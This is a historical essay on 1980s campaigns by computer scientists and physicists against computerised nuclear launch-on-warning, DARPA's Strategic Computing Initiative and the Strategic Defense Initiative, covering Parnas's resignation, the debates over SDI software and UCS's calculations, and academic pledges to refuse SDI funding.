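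Specialists outside CPSR knew of the problem. Ashton Carter (1985), writing in *Scientific American*, described the "unsettling suggestion" that some uncertainty would remain however good the equipment and training became. He complained that warnings were more common than constructive advice on reducing the dangers. Borning did offer some advice. He wanted governments to avoid putting leaders under pressure to fire quickly, and he discussed Blair's proposal that the United States wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. But he concluded that the threat of nuclear war was a political problem with political solutions.

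### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1983, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in *Strategic Computing*, a plan for five years of research at a cost of $600 million. The initiative would develop artificial intelligence for autonomous vehicles, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The military had long paid for such research, but *Computing, research, and war*, a 1989 article, dates the military's demand for specific products to the 1980s.

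DARPA argued that battles were becoming too fast for people to manage without computers, and too unpredictable for computers with "inflexible logic". It therefore wanted machines that could adapt to the unexpected. In its plan, it cited defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case, in which commanders would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and that they therefore should not make decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic.

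They explained the reasoning in a version for *Communications of the ACM*, which *Computers and People* reprinted. Someone giving a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will deal with them with common sense. The expert systems of the time had no such background knowledge, and nobody knew how to write it all down. DARPA itself had said that war was unpredictable, so it was proposing to use these programs where they were most likely to fail.

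The point about common sense depended on the programs of the 1980s, but any program would be difficult to test because nobody could rehearse a nuclear crisis. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also conceded that in some situations neither computers nor people might be able to decide reliably. Keeping a person in charge would therefore not be enough if that person had only four minutes to decide.

To show how far official confidence went, they quoted a 1984 exchange between Senator Joseph Biden and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, about space weapons. Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

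Many computer scientists nevertheless supported Strategic Computing. Mark Stefik, who worked at PARC, where the three critics had also worked, published a favourable assessment in 1985. Finn and DuPont cite it as an example of how researchers there argued for the programme. Its supporters saw a chance to change computer science for generations. Finn and DuPont note that DARPA's managers had experience of funding such research, and had included the military applications to satisfy generals and justify the cost to Congress. A researcher could reasonably accept the applications as a condition of funding for valuable general work. This is a decent argument for taking the money, but it does not show that the weapons would be reliable, and generals might well expect to get what DARPA had promised them.

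Jon Jacky is harsher in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023), a collection of his writings from the 1980s. He accuses computer scientists who defended the programme of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". CPSR's members also worried about the programme's effect on research. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to DARPA tying research to military objectives and strict timetables.

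### Reaching the public

CPSR's warning reached some readers through the physicians' group IPPNW, which published Borning's first article. IPPNW then held a symposium on unintentional nuclear war at its 1985 congress in Budapest, for which Smith (1985) prepared a paper on the limits of proving programs correct. A shortened version of Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* later appeared in *Breakthrough*, a book for general readers.

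Computer networks also helped. According to Science for the People, a radical science magazine, CPSR members helped launch C-NET in 1984 to share information about nuclear weapons. The second issue of RISKS Forum (1985), an email digest about computer hazards, included "Can a Computer Declare War?" by Cliff Johnson, who had helped Borning with his research. Johnson also sued the Secretary of Defense, arguing that launch on warning usurped Congress's power to declare war and left the president no time to decide.

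Americans in the 1980s were enthusiastic about computers, so audiences for CPSR's slide show needed some persuading. Steve Berlin, who toured with the show, noted that *Time* had chosen the personal computer for its "man" of the year cover. PSR's speakers faced no such enthusiasm for nuclear weapons, and they had evidence from Hiroshima. CPSR had only false alarms that officers had caught, and its opponents could count each of those as a success.

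The doctors warned about the effects of nuclear war, however it began. CPSR made the narrower argument that a computer error could start one. Preventing such errors would not protect against a deliberate attack, but the argument gave even people who believed in nuclear deterrence a reason to oppose launch on warning, since an accidental launch would start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

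## The campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative

When Ronald Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Caspar Weinberger, his Secretary of Defense, promised a "thoroughly reliable and total" defence. This was far harder than protecting missile silos, which the Nixon administration had proposed in 1969. A silo defence that stops only some of the warheads can still leave enough missiles to retaliate, but a handful of warheads that get past a city's defences can destroy it, even if it is large.

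Planners hoped to solve the problem with layers of defences. Weapons in space would attack Soviet missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while their engines were burning. Other weapons would attack the warheads as they coasted through space, and interceptors over the United States would try to stop the rest. In *The War Against "Star Wars"*, a defence of SDI in *Commentary*, the physicist Robert Jastrow (1984) calculated that three layers, each stopping 80 per cent of what reached it, would together stop 99.2 per cent. About 72 of the Soviet Union's roughly 9,000 warheads would still get through.

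SDI's critics divided the work roughly by profession. Physicists, many of them working with UCS, asked whether the weapons could destroy enough missiles, and computer scientists asked whether anybody could write the software to run them. But UCS's first report on SDI, which The New York Review of Books excerpted in 1984, already included a short version of the software argument.

### The physicists' case

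A defence of cities depended on destroying missiles in the boost phase, before their engines stopped. The largest Soviet missiles carried ten warheads each, and after the boost phase a missile could release them among many decoys. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984), an article based on UCS's work, described how one missile might also release 100 empty balloons weighing 100 grams each, with the real warheads hidden in identical balloons.

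They calculated how much power one proposed boost-phase weapon would need. Giant ground-based lasers would bounce their beams off orbiting mirrors onto the rising missiles. Destroying one missile would take about 160 megajoules, so destroying all 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles would take about 225,000 megajoules. The lasers would have to emit roughly ten times that, because energy would be lost in the atmosphere, at the mirrors and to cloud. They would have 100 seconds to emit it and would turn only 6 per cent of their electricity into light.

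The lasers would therefore need about 375,000 megawatts, more than 60 per cent of the country's generating capacity. At $300 a kilowatt, the power stations alone would cost over $100 billion. UCS's first report had put their cost at $40 billion, so the $100 billion figure is more useful as a guide to scale than as an estimate. It also depends on every shot hitting and the Soviet Union doing nothing in response.

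The Soviet Union could counter the system in many ways. The Fletcher panel, which advised the Pentagon, had received a study showing that a missile could finish its boost phase and release its warheads within 60 seconds if it gave up at most a fifth of its payload. Soviet engineers could also put boosters without warheads in fake silos, and American satellites would have to shoot at them too. A satellite travelling in the opposite direction to a laser station could release one-ounce pellets, each able to go through 15 centimetres of steel. Cruise missiles would fly too low for the space weapons to hit.

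Bethe and his colleagues also expected SDI to speed up the arms race. The United States had developed missiles with several warheads to get past Soviet defences, then deployed them even after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited those defences. A weak shield might be especially dangerous in a crisis. Although it could not stop a full Soviet attack, it might stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to fire first. These arguments depended on how governments behave, a subject on which the group had no special authority as physicists, though several of them had advised the government on weapons for decades.

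### The dispute over UCS's numbers

UCS had calculated that covering the Soviet missile fields would take 2,400 laser satellites. Jastrow checked this by marking the fields on a piece of celluloid, pinning it to a map at the North Pole and turning it to imitate the earth's rotation. He found that about 200 satellites would be enough, and computer studies at the Livermore weapons laboratory had put the number at 90. UCS had also estimated that a particle-beam weapon, which fires a stream of atoms, would need an accelerator weighing 40,000 tons, but the right figure was about 25 tons.

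Both mistakes made SDI look worse. Jastrow thought the UCS scientists had checked these results less carefully because they already believed SDI was a bad idea. He did not accuse them of lying.

Six of the UCS scientists replied in *Commentary* in March 1985. They admitted both errors, said they had publicly corrected them within five weeks, and gave a new estimate of 300 satellites. They then argued from Jastrow's own numbers. One Livermore calculation called for 120 lasers to destroy 1,400 missiles in 150 seconds. If the Soviet Union added 3,000 small missiles that burned for only 40 seconds, they calculated, the United States would need about 964 more satellites (120 × 3,000/1,400 × 150/40). At Jastrow's price of $1 billion each, the satellites would cost nearly $1 trillion, compared with about $50 billion for the missiles.

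Jastrow believed that the number of satellites needed rose only with the square root of the number of missiles, which would make the defense much cheaper. Ashton Carter, who had written a study of SDI for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, answered that the number rose almost in direct proportion.

Jastrow was probably right about how the errors got through, and the errors gave SDI's supporters an easy way to dismiss the whole report. But most of the countermeasures would have worked as well against 90 satellites as against 2,400. Donald Kerr, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told senators that UCS had been "totally in error" in at least one case, yet had done the country a service by raising the issues.

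The two sides also argued about who counted as an expert. Jastrow quoted Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist at Livermore, who called Bethe one of the best physicists alive but pointed out that he was neither a rocket engineer nor a general. The UCS scientists replied that Bethe, Garwin and Henry Kendall had over eighty years of combined experience with military systems, and that their study panel included an admiral.

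### Parnas's resignation

In June 1985 Jacky published an article in *The Atlantic* on SDI's software, which he believes was the first on the problem in a popular magazine. David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, drew far more attention to the argument a few weeks later. He was one of nine scientists advising the SDI office on computing, a job that paid $1,000 a day, and he resigned on 28 June. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported his resignation in the *New York Times*.

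Parnas had helped develop the software for a Navy fighter-bomber and said he did not object to weapons work in general. He sent the SDI office eight short essays with his resignation and later published them together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). They begin by explaining why software is less reliable than most other engineering products. In a traditional machine, small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the results, so engineers can test some cases and work out the rest mathematically. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can send it down a different path. Nobody can test every path, and traditional engineering mathematics does not help with the untested ones.

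SDI would make this worse. Its programs would have to recognise Soviet missiles and tell warheads from decoys, so programmers would have to make assumptions about what each looked like. The Soviet Union could change their appearance on the day of the attack. The programmers also could not know which of the system's own satellites and communication links would still be working.

As with the warning systems that Borning studied, nobody could test SDI under real conditions. Even a minor change to military aircraft software goes through ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still turn up in combat.

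Programmers also repair military software in the field. Parnas described debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. But a missile attack might be over in 30 minutes, leaving no time to find and fix an error.

He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might work, but nobody could know that beforehand. At a debate that December he argued that a government that did not trust its shield would keep its nuclear missiles, while Soviet planners would have to assume that the shield worked. The Soviet Union would then react as if the United States had a working defence, even though the United States could not rely on it.

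CPSR circulated Parnas's papers although he did not share all of its objections. According to Finn and DuPont, it saw him as an ally within military research. He suited the expert witness model better than most CPSR members did because nobody could easily attribute his conclusions to pacifism.

### The replies

Commander James Offutt of the SDI office told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He said the purpose of the research was to find better ones, and that computer simulations could provide realistic tests.

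John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, conceded much less. In a letter drafted that July, McCarthy (1985) wrote that SDI's opponents "have no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". The Fletcher panel expected SDI to need 6 to 10 million instructions, and McCarthy said that the telephone company AT&T had put a 50-million-line program into service and that it had worked from the start. He argued that engineers could test SDI in simulated battles harder than any real one and prove mathematically that parts of the software were correct.

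McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled SDI out, but Parnas's argument did not need one. The telephone comparison is also weaker than it looks. Barry Shein of Boston University recalled in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an email newsletter, that a friend at the phone company could fill an evening with stories of its failures. Callers who lost their connection just dialled again. A simulated attack would contain only the Soviet tricks that its programmers had thought of. The same weakness had let the rising moon set off a false alarm in the warning system in 1960.

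In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of working notes, McCarthy made the better point that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. A defence that stopped only some missiles could make Soviet planners less sure of what they would hit. This goal was reasonable, but much smaller than Reagan's.

### The debates at MIT and Stanford

In October 1985 Parnas argued his case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, a well-known critic of his fellow computer scientists' ambitions, took his side and said that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications they could not know in advance. CPSR's Boston chapter made the video of the evening and probably helped to organise it, though *Star Wars*, Bowyer's review of the recording, does not name the organiser.

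Charles Seitz, who had invented an early parallel computer, replied that everything depended on the design. He outlined a hierarchy that would divide the work among levels of computers. Danny Cohen, also defending SDI, suggested that the software's size might even become an asset. A hierarchy makes each piece easier to write and test, but programmers would still not know what the Soviet Union would do, and the pieces would still have to work together the first time.

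Parnas appeared with Richard Garwin at Stanford on 19 December, in a debate with almost the same title. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member, described it in the Arms-Discussion Digest but did not say who had organised it. McCarthy opened the debate by saying he doubted it would have much technical content.

Garwin explained how the Soviet Union could make real missiles look like decoys, for instance by programming them to stagger in flight. Instead of missile defence, he proposed that each side cut its arsenal to 1,000 warheads. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that the programme cost only 1 per cent of the defence budget, and that defence might prove about ten times cheaper than offence.

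Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist and a member of the panel that Parnas had left, agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher panel's design. He wanted to do without a central management system. Each satellite would have its own sensors, weapons and software and would fight independently, so engineers could test the satellites one at a time. Different companies could write the programs, and he joked that the KGB could write one.

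Parnas answered that a fleet of satellites was still a system, whatever Lipton called it, and that the satellites would need to share information to have any chance of success. He also argued that multiplying the layers' success rates, as Jastrow had done, was valid only if the layers failed independently. Nobody had shown that they would, and a trick that defeated one layer might also defeat the next.

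### Pledges, petitions and coalitions

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois asked colleagues to refuse SDI money. In their pledge, reprinted in Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018), they called the programme "ill-conceived and dangerous". Their three main reasons were that a reliable defence of the population was not technically feasible, that a more limited one would escalate the arms race, and that SDI money threatened academic freedom because successful research might become secret. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

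By 13 May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments. The total was nearly 7,000 by October. Signers went beyond offering expert testimony by withholding their labour and giving up possible grants. The pledge also put pressure on colleagues. Jack Ruina, who was himself deeply concerned about SDI's goals, urged "extreme caution" about this in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*.

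Eight computer scientists at Berkeley made a similar promise in late 1985 in the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. The signers, who included Manuel Blum and Richard Karp, two leading theorists of computation, called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise" and refused its money. They objected to SDI in much the same terms as the physicists and, oddly, did not mention software, the problem they knew most about.

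UCS ran its own campaign, and in May 1985 it released an appeal signed by more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985). A UCS advertisement quoted in Physics Today called SDI militarily foolish, "economically ruinous" and "morally repugnant". In another petition, Hohenberg, Kerrebrock and colleagues objected to the administration's suggestion that scientists almost unanimously supported SDI. John Backus, who led the creation of the programming language Fortran, signed it, as did physicists such as Philip Anderson.

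Individuals from both fields signed together, but there is much less evidence that their organisations were allied. There is no known record of CPSR joining the Professionals' Coalition for Nuclear Arms Control, an umbrella group for professional organisations, or signing a joint statement with PSR or UCS. This does not rule out membership, though CPSR's rule against lobbying for particular bills would have made membership awkward. The available evidence suggests that CPSR and UCS worked in parallel, and that people like Parnas and Garwin met on the same platforms.

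### Physicists, computer scientists and Congress

In *Speaking as scientists*, Rebecca Slayton, a historian of the missile defence debates, finds that physicists reached some consensus by appealing to natural laws, while computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice. Physicists could settle some of their disputes by calculation. UCS, for example, withdrew its figure of 2,400 satellites after others showed it was wrong. Even Edward Teller, one of SDI's keenest supporters, had said that "lasers in space won't fill the bill" because an enemy could destroy them before attacking.

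Parnas and McCarthy had no agreed calculation that could settle their dispute. Parnas argued that software is unreliable because it lacks the mathematics other engineers use, and that lack also helps to explain why he could not prove his case to colleagues who disagreed. Still, computer scientists were taken more seriously than before. According to Kanakia's *Who Speaks for Science?*, a report on a talk by Slayton, officials in the 1960s could easily dismiss similar warnings as pessimism. By the 1980s the field had more prestige and its members sat on Pentagon panels, so a resignation from one could make the front page.

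The critics' effect on SDI itself is hard to measure. Congress had cut $400 million from the programme's request the year before Parnas resigned, so his papers cannot explain that cut. In July 1985 Mohr expected another cut of at least $700 million. Members of Congress also had budgetary reasons to hesitate, since estimates for a complete system ran from $400 billion to $800 billion. But they kept paying for research, and SDI cost $22 billion over eight years. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* noted that SDI and the Pentagon were funding a growing share of physics even as more physicists signed petitions.

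The government never built the shield. The end of the Cold War removed the main reason for it before anyone had to decide on full deployment, so the critics cannot claim to have stopped it on their own. They had more visible success in changing the technical argument. By the end of 1985, an official of the SDI office had conceded that existing programming methods would probably be inadequate, and one of the office's advisers had given up on the central control system that Parnas attacked.

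Many of the physicists turned to other subjects after the Cold War, as the Arms Control Association's *Once More Into the Breach* recounts, and a new Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction later tried to bring them back. In January 2025, twelve years after CPSR dissolved, President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, soon called Golden Dome, which would again put interceptors in space. That March an American Physical Society panel published a study that found even a small North Korean attack would be very difficult to stop. Laura Grego, a UCS physicist who had worked on it, became one of Golden Dome's most prominent technical critics.
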